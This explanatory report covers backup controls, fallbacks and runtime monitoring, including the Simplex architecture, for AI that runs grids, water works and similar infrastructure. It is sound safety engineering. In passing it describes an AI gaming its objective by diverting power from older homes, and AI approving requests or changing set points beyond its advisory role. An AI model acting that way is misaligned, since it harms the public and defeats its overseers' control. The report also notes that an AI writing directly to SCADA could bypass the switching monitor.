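# Backup controls and early anomaly detection for AI that operates critical infrastructure

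## Where does AI run critical infrastructure today, and what counts as a malfunction?

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long: electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and the larger industrial plants. Automatic machinery has run much of it for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) came later. AI here means software that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Operators use it to forecast demand, to sort through alarms and paperwork and, in a few places, to move equipment directly. Like any software, it can malfunction, and a town's water supply has to keep running while people look for the cause.

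Engineers prepare for that in two ways. They plan a fallback, which is any action or mode of operation that replaces the AI once it is no longer trustworthy, such as a simpler controller that keeps the plant running or a valve that closes. They also watch for anomalies (measurements, inputs or actions that differ from what normal operation would produce) so that the fallback starts early enough to help.

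The urgency of these safeguards depends on how much AI already controls. The deployments that operators themselves describe are so far much more modest than what Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) predict in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course, and they may well be right about the direction.

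### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. It is arranged in layers, and chlorine dosing at a water works is a good example.

At the bottom level, an analyser measures the chlorine in the water and a pump injects more or less of it. A local controller, usually a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, compares the analyser's reading with a target value (the set point) and speeds up or slows down the pump. It does this continuously and automatically. Above it is the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from many local controllers, stores and displays them, raises alarms and sends new set points to the controllers. At the top is the operator, who sees that rain has muddied the river, decides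 that the water needs a higher dose and enters it. An electrical substation has the same layers, with current sensors at the bottom, protection relays as the local controllers and a dispatcher in a distant control room at the top.

AI can run at any of these layers, and the layer matters more than the type of model. Suppose a model uses river sensor data to estimate how much chlorine the water will need. If it only displays the estimate, an error can mislead the operator. If it writes the set point in SCADA, it changes the dose for a whole town, though the local controller may still reject values outside fixed limits. If it replaces the control loop inside the local controller, few checks remain between its output and the pump.

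The first of these arrangements is advisory AI, which recommends an action that a person must carry out or approve. The other two are closed-loop AI, whose outputs change the equipment or network directly, without a person approving each action. Ordinary chlorine controllers already work in a closed loop. The new element is a learned model inside the loop, whose behaviour in an unusual situation nobody can predict by reading its code.

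### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Electricity has the fullest public record, and in its best-documented case the AI advises human operators. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs most of the state's grid. Owners of power stations and lines send it a request before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. Its staff check each request because an error can carry into the studies that real-time operation relies on. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described a pilot that California ISO began in 2025 with the software vendor OATI. A language-model assistant called Genie was to look for anomalies in new requests, work out which transmission paths the requests affect and recommend next steps, while operators kept the final decision. Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, which makes invented answers less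 likely because the software fetches relevant documents and composes its answers from them.

Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool had moved into production by the summer of 2026. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the tool, and is describing a talk by its customer. In the western region where the California ISO coordinates reliability, more than 500 generation outage requests and 200 transmission outage requests arrive every day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Genie now goes through about 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. One of its software agents monitors critical outages continuously, and others run when triggered by an event.

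The software runs without anyone prompting it, but it is still advisory because the reviewers decide. People easily confuse running unprompted with having control over equipment. An agent that works unsupervised all night may have no such control, while a crude learned controller wired to a valve has a great deal.

Khuhro gives times but no error rates. To judge safety, we need to know how often Genie misses a faulty request that a reviewer would have caught. When the audience asked how to test for such misses, the panel suggested comparing the output with classical tools, validating each use and each area separately, and keeping people as a second line of defence. People will catch fewer of these misses if they come to spend most of their time on requests that the tool has flagged.

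Other advisory tools are at earlier stages. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a set of agents that operators question in plain language. One agent schedules generation; another takes weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane and checks which equipment might fail and how the outages would spread. Language models coordinate the agents, but established simulation tools produce the numbers, to keep the models from making them up. The laboratory reports consistently correct results with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but on standard test models of a grid, which lack the interruptions, missing data and ambiguous requests of a live control room. Slides by EPRI (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute, which is the American utilities' research body, present an application that lets operators ask a language model about real-time alarms and network data.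 *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) proposes agents that operate engineers' simulation software under human guidance.

ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electric load, uses machine learning mainly to forecast. Its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in service, which predict how full the grid's batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections, a use further from controlling the grid than forecasting is. The federal Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is likewise funding AI tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid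 Burden* (Larson, 2026).

Confirmed closed-loop cases are scarce. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory survey of transmission and distribution utilities for the Department of Energy, found that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because of safety concerns. It reports that successful closed-loop examples exist and cites Entergy Louisiana, whose system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, then either reconfigures the network or sends out a crew. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. That figure is second-hand, however, and it is unclear how many of the 536 came from automatic switching, since sending a crew to replace a transformer is not really closed-loop control.

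Closed-loop AI is more established on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that have, for some years, automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. RAND modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that such systems more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. A malfunction that is only a nuisance in one building would disturb the grid if it happened in thousands at once, even if no grid operator had installed any AI.

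Nearly all the AI that grid operators and laboratories describe in their own control rooms is therefore advisory. These descriptions may be incomplete, because a utility could acquire closed-loop AI in a routine equipment upgrade without announcing it. Stewart and colleagues note that small utilities mostly buy products with AI already inside them, and that AI is also arriving in field devices. The meter manufacturer Itron, for example, is adding processors that can run AI models to a platform with more than 13 million endpoints, with voltage optimisation among the possible uses.

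Official bodies have been slower to write about AI that operates infrastructure than about AI's demand for electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in 2024, before the California pilot and GridMind. It has no obvious successor. The NERC releases listed in *NERC Large Load Actions*, a May 2026 talk by its chief engineer (Lauby, 2026), concern data centres whose demand can suddenly vanish from the grid, but a talk on large loads is weak evidence about NERC's other work. The closest follow-up is SAFERai.power, a joint project led by EPRI, with NERC as a founding member. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the project is meant to produce a common framework of failure modes,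 autonomy levels and guardrails, and an open-source toolkit for assessing systems before utilities deploy them. For OT in general, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued joint guidance in December 2025, which Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, describes as built on four principles.

### Five kinds of malfunction

An AI system malfunctions when it stops doing what the plant needs, whether or not its code contains a fault. This definition is deliberately wide because some of the worst cases involve software that works exactly as its makers built it. It is useful to distinguish five kinds of malfunction because they appear in different places and some are hardly visible at all.

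The simplest malfunction is that the system stops responding. A server crashes, a link to a cloud data centre drops, or a model takes ten minutes to produce an answer that usually takes two seconds. If the system is an advisory tool, staff go back to doing the work by hand, and at the California ISO they would again need to find hours for reviewing. In a closed loop, the failure is harder to notice because the equipment may keep following the last command it received. A chlorine pump that keeps delivering yesterday's dose looks normal on the screen until the river water changes and needs a different dose.

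A system can also work as designed but act on bad input. This happened at ERCOT with ordinary optimisation software that involved no AI. ERCOT's dispatch program decides how much each power station should generate and sets prices. When market staff traced odd prices back to their origin, they found that most came from erroneous data that various sources had fed into the program. ERCOT's rule-based checks were slow and prone to error, and some problems could remain undetected for over six months. Speakers from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, on the panel that Khuhro reports, warned that stale or ungoverned data leads AI agents to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. A language model may well fill an empty field with something plausible, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message.

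Drift is a slower malfunction, in which the model stays the same while conditions move away from its training data. Stewart and colleagues describe how data centres could cause this in demand forecasts, because their consumption follows their computing work and has little to do with the weather and time of day that forecasters have always relied on. A model trained before the data centres were built would get worse month by month, with no clear point of failure. ERCOT says that models for power systems need continual tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very fast. Drift can also be sudden. RAND warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data hardly covered. In such cases, conditions depart from the training data within an hour.

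An AI system can also pursue the wrong target competently. In a hypothetical example from RAND, an AI told to maximise the grid's performance might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes because doing so would raise its score. Similarly, an optimiser told to minimise pumping costs at a waterworks might let the storage tanks run low every afternoon and refill them at night, when electricity is cheap, leaving the fire brigade without a reserve. In such cases, the sensor readings are accurate and the commands are all permitted. The mistake is in the objective the system was given, so a check that compares its behaviour with its instructions will find nothing wrong.

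Last, an AI may act outside its authority. For example, an assistant that should only flag a doubtful outage request might approve it, or an advisory tool with a working SCADA password might change a set point itself. The panel in Khuhro's account heard about a harmless version of this problem, in which language models ignore instructions and return a database query in the wrong language, which wastes a minute. "Advisory" ought to describe what the software is able to do. If it only describes what the software has been told to do, the system can still control equipment without a person's approval, as a closed-loop system does.

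RAND's researchers found a problem that fits none of the five. They ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, and as they gave more operators AI, the grid's overall performance began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it could not make sense of what their neighbours were doing or respond well as conditions began to fluctuate. This could happen without any single system malfunctioning. The result comes only from simulation, but it suggests that checking each AI against its own specification will miss some problems that arise between systems.

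### The time available

Different parts of an infrastructure run at very different speeds. A protection relay, the device that detects a short circuit and orders a breaker to open, works in milliseconds. Process control, such as the chlorine loop, works over seconds to minutes. Dispatch, which sets how much each power station generates, works over minutes to hours. Planning can start months ahead, and the California ISO begins looking at some outages 90 to 120 days in advance. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar range for AI on the grid, with slow models in the cloud for day-ahead planning and fast ones embedded in field devices for fine adjustment in real time. Today's advisory tools are mostly used for the slower tasks, where a person has time to approve each action. A person can't approve a relay's decision, because the equipment would trip or burn before a dispatcher had read the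 message.

Whether a fallback helps at all comes down to a sum:

detection delay + decision time + switching time + time the fallback needs to act < time to harm

Detection delay runs from the start of the malfunction to the alarm, even if the first visible symptom comes much later. Decision time is how long a person or an automatic rule then takes to determine that the AI must give up control. Switching time is how long control takes to pass to the fallback. The fallback also needs time to work, because valves close slowly and heavy pumps slow down gradually. Time to harm runs from the start of the malfunction until damage becomes unavoidable.

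This example illustrates the sum with invented but reasonable numbers. A closed-loop AI at the water works begins to add too much chlorine. After dosing, the water flows through a 300-cubic-metre tank at 600 cubic metres an hour, so it takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet and the town's mains. The fallback is to close the outlet valve. The analyser takes three minutes to produce a reading, and the alarm waits two more minutes so that one noisy value does not set it off. The analyser can go just after the dosing pump or at the far end of the tank.

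| Minutes | Analyser after the dosing pump | Analyser at the tank outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 5 | 35 |
| Decision time (operator) | 10 | 10 |
| Switching time | 1 | 1 |
| Valve closes | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 50 |
| Time to harm | 30 | 30 |

With the analyser at the outlet, the alarm sounds too late for a faster valve or a better-trained operator to help. Moving the analyser solves this, but it leaves less time to respond than the 30 minutes suggest. Water does not flow through a tank evenly, so some of the overdosed water will take a shorter path and arrive sooner.

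The terms also vary from one occasion to the next, and an average doesn't show this variation. In the left-hand column, everything except the operator's decision adds up to 10 minutes, which leaves the operator just under 20 minutes to decide. If the operator is busy with a burst main and takes 20 minutes or longer on one alarm in twenty, the protection fails one time in twenty, even if the average decision takes only 10 minutes. A designer therefore has to estimate how likely the left side of the inequality is to reach the right side, and judge whether that probability is tolerable given the harm that would result.

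The five kinds of malfunction affect different terms of the sum. A monitor can detect a dead server within seconds. Drift and wrong targets can stretch the detection delay to months, as the bad data at ERCOT did, though there the harm was to prices and was correctable in principle. Advisory AI also changes the sum, because a reviewer decides before the action. Rejecting a bad recommendation stops the malfunction before it affects the plant. If the reviewer accepts it, the detection delay begins, and the reviewer is then unlikely to raise the alarm, having just judged the action sound.

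## What can take over when the AI fails?

When an AI has to give up control, something else must run the plant or shut it down. Engineers have five main options, which differ mostly in how much service they preserve. A conventional backup controller may maintain full service, and holding the last safe setting can maintain it for a while. Reduced service and manual operation lower capacity or speed, and a shutdown stops all service until somebody restarts the plant. Most plants need several of these options in sequence, because the one that preserves the most service also tends to need the most working equipment.

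### From full service to none

At the water works, the backup controller could be the ordinary chlorine loop that the AI replaced. It may use more chlorine than a good AI would, but engineers understand well how such loops behave. It works if its measurements are sound, its settings suit the current plant, and the switching rule, which decides when control passes to the loop, acts while the loop can still correct the problem. The loop becomes dangerous if neglected. After two years of AI control, staff may have replaced the pump without retuning the old loop, or the plant may be running closer to its limits than the old loop can handle.

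An even simpler backup is to hold a setting, so that a pump keeps running at a speed the AI chose before it failed. This is fine as long as nothing else changes. Suppose a pump fills a storage tank at 600 cubic metres an hour and the town draws the same amount overnight. If the town starts to draw 900 in the morning, a tank holding 1,200 cubic metres will be empty in four hours. Every held setting works for only a limited time, sometimes hours and sometimes a second or two, and operators should know beforehand how long that is. Software that holds the most recent command may hold a faulty one, so the controller has to keep a copy of an earlier setting that passed its checks.

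Reduced service means giving up part of the load to save the rest. A mobile network can drop video and keep emergency calls, and a grid can disconnect some districts to keep power on in others. This works when the cut relieves whatever is in short supply. It can also backfire. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official inquiry into the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, notes that emergency schemes often disconnect local solar generation along with the customers on the same line, just when the grid needs that power.

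Manual operation can keep much of the traffic moving. In September 2025, automation trouble forced air traffic controllers at Denver to hand off flights manually, and delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom*. The next day, a telecommunications failure stopped flights at Dallas for about five hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, found another way to release flights from their gates, but an American Airlines executive quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* called it extremely slow. Manual operation suits work that can wait for a person who still practises doing it by hand. A plan that relies on people to act within seconds, or on staff the owner has since let go, is dangerous because it looks like a fallback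 on paper.

Shutdown depends on less than any other fallback. A spring, for example, can close a valve without power, software or an operator. Shutting down is the right choice when the stopped plant stays safe for as long as repairs take, but a bad one when people depend on the service minute by minute.

### Why a reactor can stop and a grid cannot

A chemical reactor is usually fail-safe, meaning that a failure brings it to a safe state, where it can stay without causing harm. Its protective equipment shuts the feed valves, leaves the cooling on and, in some designs, injects a chemical that stops the reaction. The company loses a batch and perhaps a few days of production. The cooling still has to keep working, because some reactions continue to produce heat after the feed has stopped.

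Grids, mobile networks and air traffic control have to be fail-operational, meaning that they must still provide at least the essential service after a failure. Hospitals and water pumps need constant electricity, and a dead grid is hard to restart because many power stations need outside power to start up. After the 2025 blackout, some regions of Spain waited as long as 16 hours for power, and several attempts to restart local areas from scratch failed, according to Power Magazine. Mobile networks carry emergency calls and the calls of engineers repairing other systems. Failed voice links at distribution companies and power stations slowed the recovery in Spain and Portugal.

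Air traffic control can safely stop some of its work, but not all of it. Controllers can halt departures because an aircraft at the gate is safe and can stay there all night. They must keep serving aircraft in the air, which need radio and radar until they land.

Whether a failure counts as safe also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A power station that disconnects when the voltage is too high protects its own equipment, and its owner would call that fail-safe, but the grid loses supply at a bad moment. Similarly, a vendor who promises that an AI controller "fails safe" may mean only that the controller stops sending commands, which doesn't guarantee that the plant will stay safe.

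### A protective layer that the AI cannot command

Where a safe state exists, industrial plants usually reach it through a safety instrumented system, a separate protective layer with its own sensor, logic computer and valve or breaker. On a reactor, for example, it measures the pressure and cuts off the feed above a fixed limit. The main controller cannot raise that limit, delay the shutoff or reopen the valve. If an AI running the main controls fails in a way nobody foresaw, the shutoff will still work, provided that the limit covers the harm in question.

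Two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission govern these systems: IEC 61508 in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. They grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which depends among other things on the average probability that the function fails when the plant needs it. For functions that the plant needs no more than about once a year, the bands are:

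| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These probabilities depend heavily on testing, because a seized valve looks normal until someone tries to close it. Suppose valves seize at a rate of λ per year and staff test them every T years. A seized valve then goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average, so the probability that a valve is stuck at a random moment is roughly λT/2. With one seizure in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and yearly tests, the probability is 1 per cent. Quarterly tests reduce it to 0.25 per cent, and testing only every five years raises it to about 5 per cent.

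The standards also require evidence that designers built the hardware and software with suitable care. That evidence is hard to produce for a learned model, because its failures depend on the situations it encounters and nobody has a reliable list of those. This is a good reason to keep the AI out of the protective layer and let it work within the limits that layer enforces.

The trip reacts to a physical quantity such as pressure, so it will not respond to an AI that pursues the wrong target while every reading stays in range. An AI that saves energy by running the plant very close to the limit may also trigger the trip every week instead of once a year. At that frequency, the bands in the table no longer apply, and the standards instead use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

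### Two working designs

Closed-loop AI has a longer public record in cooling and chemicals than on the grid, and two companies have described systems that ran real equipment.

In 2016, a tool from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. By 2018 the software was applying the settings directly. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the software runs in the cloud, and every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would change energy use. It discards options in which it has little confidence, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. The local control system checks that choice against its own limits before applying it.

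In DeepMind's data centre cooling system, the fallback is the rule-based automation on site. Operators can return to it at any time, and the system switches to it automatically if the safety constraints are breached, with a gradual transfer to avoid jolting the equipment. The backup is sound, since such rules had run data centres for years, and it does not need the cloud. Cooling also tolerates brief faults fairly well, because a hall full of servers takes some time to overheat. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from the same approach at two outside facilities. All of these figures come from the developers.

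Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to run a distillation column at a chemical plant then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted the controller permanently and that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

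If the AI fails, the column can revert to manual control. Operators had been setting the valves by hand before the AI took over, because conventional automatic control had not coped with the column. They can take the AI out of the loop and resume control as soon as they see a liquid level drifting, whereas an automatic trigger, such as a level outside its band or a missing measurement, would have to alert someone ready to take over. This fallback was excellent on the first day because the staff had been doing the job for years, but they get less practice while the AI runs the column well, so the fallback gets worse each year.

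### When one fault disables both

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the system it replaces. If two protective channels each fail on 1 per cent of demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only 0.01 per cent of demands.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Engineers call this share β (beta). With p for the failure probability of one channel,

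probability that both fail ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

= (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01

= 0.000081 + 0.001 ≈ 0.11%

The pair is about eleven times more likely to fail than it looked, which on probability alone moves it from the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 into SIL 2. Nearly all of that probability comes from shared causes, so adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would lower it only to 0.10 per cent, while cutting β to 1 per cent would lower it to 0.02 per cent. Separating two channels is therefore often a better use of money than adding another.

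Sharing a sensor between an AI and its backup is probably the easiest mistake to make. If a fouled chlorine analyser reads too low, the AI raises the dose, and an ordinary control loop that takes over using the same analyser will raise it too. For this kind of fault, β (the share of failures that affect both systems at once) is close to 100 per cent, however different the two programs are.

A second copy of the same model protects against a crashed server, but it will make the same mistake on the same input. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. They add that a model's own confidence cannot serve as an independent check because it has the same blind spots as the model. Their company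 sells a system built on this principle, but the argument holds without the product.

Primary and backup systems can share cloud services and power supplies in less visible ways. A backup controller on the premises may need a cloud service to verify a password or a licence. Two controllers in separate cabinets may depend on one battery. In Dallas, the FAA had primary and secondary data paths, but CBS News reports that two cut fibre-optic cables affected both. The FAA also faulted a contractor for not ensuring that the redundancy worked.

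Nobody can yet look up β, the share of failures that would disable both an AI and its backup, because too few installations have a record of failures. An engineer can still list what the two share and disconnect each item in a test to see whether the backup keeps running.

### A backup line that spread the fault

The formula assumes that a failed channel simply goes silent. A failure in the American air traffic network on 13 November 2026 showed that faults can also spread through the backup. AI was not the cause. The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI tool called SMART, but its maker denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, also saw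 no evidence of AI-related issues.

The trouble began when L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. In testimony quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford told Congress that the primary fibre-optic line had a fault the technician did not know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals. The flood spread across the network to the control centres. The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, and its older equipment could not keep up.

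A backup line normally keeps a site connected when the primary line fails, but here the site was flooding the network, and better links let such a site do more damage. Radar and radio became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that this at times affected both primary and backup lines. The network needs a way to cut off the site causing such a fault. L3Harris eventually did this by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a second suspect site in Texas.

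Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers and pilots used them to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. A nationwide ground stop held departing flights at their airports. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) puts the first inconsistent data at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time and the order to stop about 18 minutes later, at 3:54. Other accounts put the order at about 3:30, so the 18 minutes are only a rough guide to how long the decision took. Controllers had also shut down the affected systems as a precaution, which is sensible when a screen may show an aircraft in the wrong place.

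The fallbacks protected passengers in the air but did much less for everyone else. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of them. Travel Noire cites a Reuters figure of more than 1.5 million passengers affected.

Bedford called his analysis preliminary, and L3Harris says instead that two types of router were incompatible. Under either account, many sites could share the weakness, and the FAA had the suspect function disabled on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford told Congress a similar router outage in 2009 had led to safeguards for design changes, but that he did not think they had been effective.

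### A defence plan for a different emergency

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also involved conventional automation, not AI. The grid's main automatic fallback was in working order and started when it should have, but it failed because its designers had built it for a different kind of emergency.

On a power grid, the fallback is load shedding. When power stations fail and demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz, and relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand match again. *System Defence Plan* (2022), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, treats frequency as one of the main measures of a grid's health.

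The voltage on Spain's grid was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and power stations help hold it down by absorbing the surplus. As the voltage climbed that day, power stations disconnected to protect their equipment. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, so the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

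ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official inquiry, reports that Spain lost 355 megawatts near Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 across five provinces a second later. At 12:33:19, frequency fell and the grid lost step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Load shedding was triggered by falling frequency, which appeared only when the collapse was almost complete.

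Load shedding may even have raised the voltage further. Agora Energiewende's *Power system stability in the age of renewable energy* (2025) says it did, citing the Spanish grid operator's report. This is plausible because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. The size of the effect is less certain, since so much generation had already been lost.

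Manually switched equipment was also too slow. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators in Spain connect them by hand. Some were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when swings in the grid were pulling the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The planned measures against those swings had also helped to raise the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that established procedures can have unintended effects as a system changes.

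Spain also had a backup for voltage. It paid some conventional power stations to control it, but several responded inadequately, according to Agora Energiewende. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that such stations broke the rules and that others disconnected while the voltage was still within the range they had to tolerate. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the stations, but the expert panel also found protective settings below the required thresholds. Red Eléctrica adds that the events went far beyond the "N-1" criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element. Meeting that criterion provides little assurance when one loss makes the next more likely.

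It is hard to say how foreseeable the blackout was. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind in Europe, while UKERC argues that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. Wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage, but a change in the Spanish rules to let them do so had been pending since 2021. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations support the case for better voltage control. A larger margin for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronised with the European grid. The panel wants shunt reactors to be controlled automatically and defence plans to respond to fast changes in voltage.

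Anyone who plans a fallback for an AI can check what the fallback would do in each possible malfunction. At a water works, for example, closing the outlet valve protects the town if the AI has added too much chlorine. But if the AI has let the storage tanks run low and the fire brigade needs water, closing that valve cuts off the supply that might have refilled the tanks.

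## How does control pass from the AI to the backup before harm is done?

With a closed-loop AI, a program usually has to decide when the backup takes over, because a person would often be too slow. In this approach, called runtime assurance, the program checks an untrusted controller while it runs and overrides it when its commands threaten safety.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. One early purpose was to let engineers install new control software in a running plant without endangering the plant if the software failed. Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and later work on AI controllers has mostly kept the architecture's structure.

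### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts. The AI, which is the untrusted controller, runs the plant most of the time. The second part is a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified keeps the plant safe. The third is a small program that sits between the two controllers and the equipment and applies the switching rule. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the plant stays under proper control even if the AI's software has bugs, because engineers certify the backup and the switching program in advance.

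The same cycle runs at every check, which may come every few milliseconds or every few seconds:

1. The switching program reads the sensors, and the AI proposes its next command.
2. The program works out where that command could take the plant by the next check.
3. If the backup could still prevent harm from there, the program passes the command on to the equipment.
4. If not, it discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

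The program checks only the plant and the proposed command, so no step in this cycle requires detecting whether the AI has malfunctioned. It treats a drifting model, an intruder's commands and a badly chosen objective the same way. A model could drift for months without triggering a switch to the backup. That may waste energy or chemicals, but it doesn't cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

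The rule, like a reactor's pressure trip, covers only harm that an engineer has defined as a limit on something measurable. It would stop the optimiser from running the storage tanks low only if someone had set a minimum reserve.

The switching program must also be the AI's only route to the equipment. If the AI can write a set point directly in SCADA, it can bypass the check by accident. The program needs a deadline for each command and must switch to the backup if no command arrives in time. Otherwise, a crashed AI would leave the valve wherever it was.

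### Why the safety limit is too late

Control must pass to the backup while the plant is still in the recoverable set, which contains all plant conditions from which the backup controller can prevent harm. If the switch waits until the plant reaches the safety limit, the backup has no time to act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set more strictly, requiring that the backup keep the plant in the set at all future times from any starting point within it. Under this definition, a condition from which the backup can keep the plant safe for only ten minutes is not recoverable.

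Some conditions are safe but no longer recoverable. For example, a water tank that overflows at 5.00 metres can still be below that level when it is too late for the backup to prevent an overflow. With the inlet valve fully open, the AI can raise the level by 0.5 centimetres per second. The switching program checks the level every 5 seconds, and the backup can only close the valve, which takes 20 seconds at a steady speed. For simplicity, this example assumes that no water leaves the tank.

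While the valve closes, the inflow falls steadily from its full rate to zero, so the level rises at an average of 0.25 centimetres per second, half the full rate. Over 20 seconds that adds 5 centimetres. A tank at 4.95 metres will therefore fill to the brim even if the backup acts at once, and above that level water will spill whatever the backup does, even though the tank still looks safe.

The program may also have checked just before the level reached the threshold. The level then rises another 2.5 centimetres in the 5 seconds before the next check. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the true level may be that much higher than the reading.

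| Reason for the margin | Margin | The AI must lose control at |
|---|---|---|
| Valve takes 20 s to close | 5.0 cm | 4.950 m |
| Up to 5 s until the next check | 2.5 cm | 4.925 m |
| Sensor may read 3 cm too low | 3.0 cm | 4.895 m |

If the sensor instead reads 3 centimetres too high, the AI loses control at a true level of 4.865 metres, and the top 13.5 centimetres of the tank go unused. Engineers call such a rule conservative because it gives up some performance to be sure of safety.

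The table also shows where money would help. Checking once a second would cut the second margin from 2.5 centimetres to 0.5 and would take little computing. A sensor accurate to 1 centimetre would also save 2 centimetres. A valve that closes in 10 seconds would save 2.5 centimetres, but a contractor would have to install it.

The 0.5 centimetres per second has to be the most that the pump and pipes can deliver, regardless of how the AI normally runs them, because the rule is meant for when the AI behaves abnormally.

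### Barrier functions

A single threshold for the water level is cruder than necessary. The rule above would take control from the AI at 4.94 metres even if the valve were nearly closed and the tank in no danger. Real plants have dozens of interacting quantities, and a separate threshold for each would rule out even more safe operating conditions.

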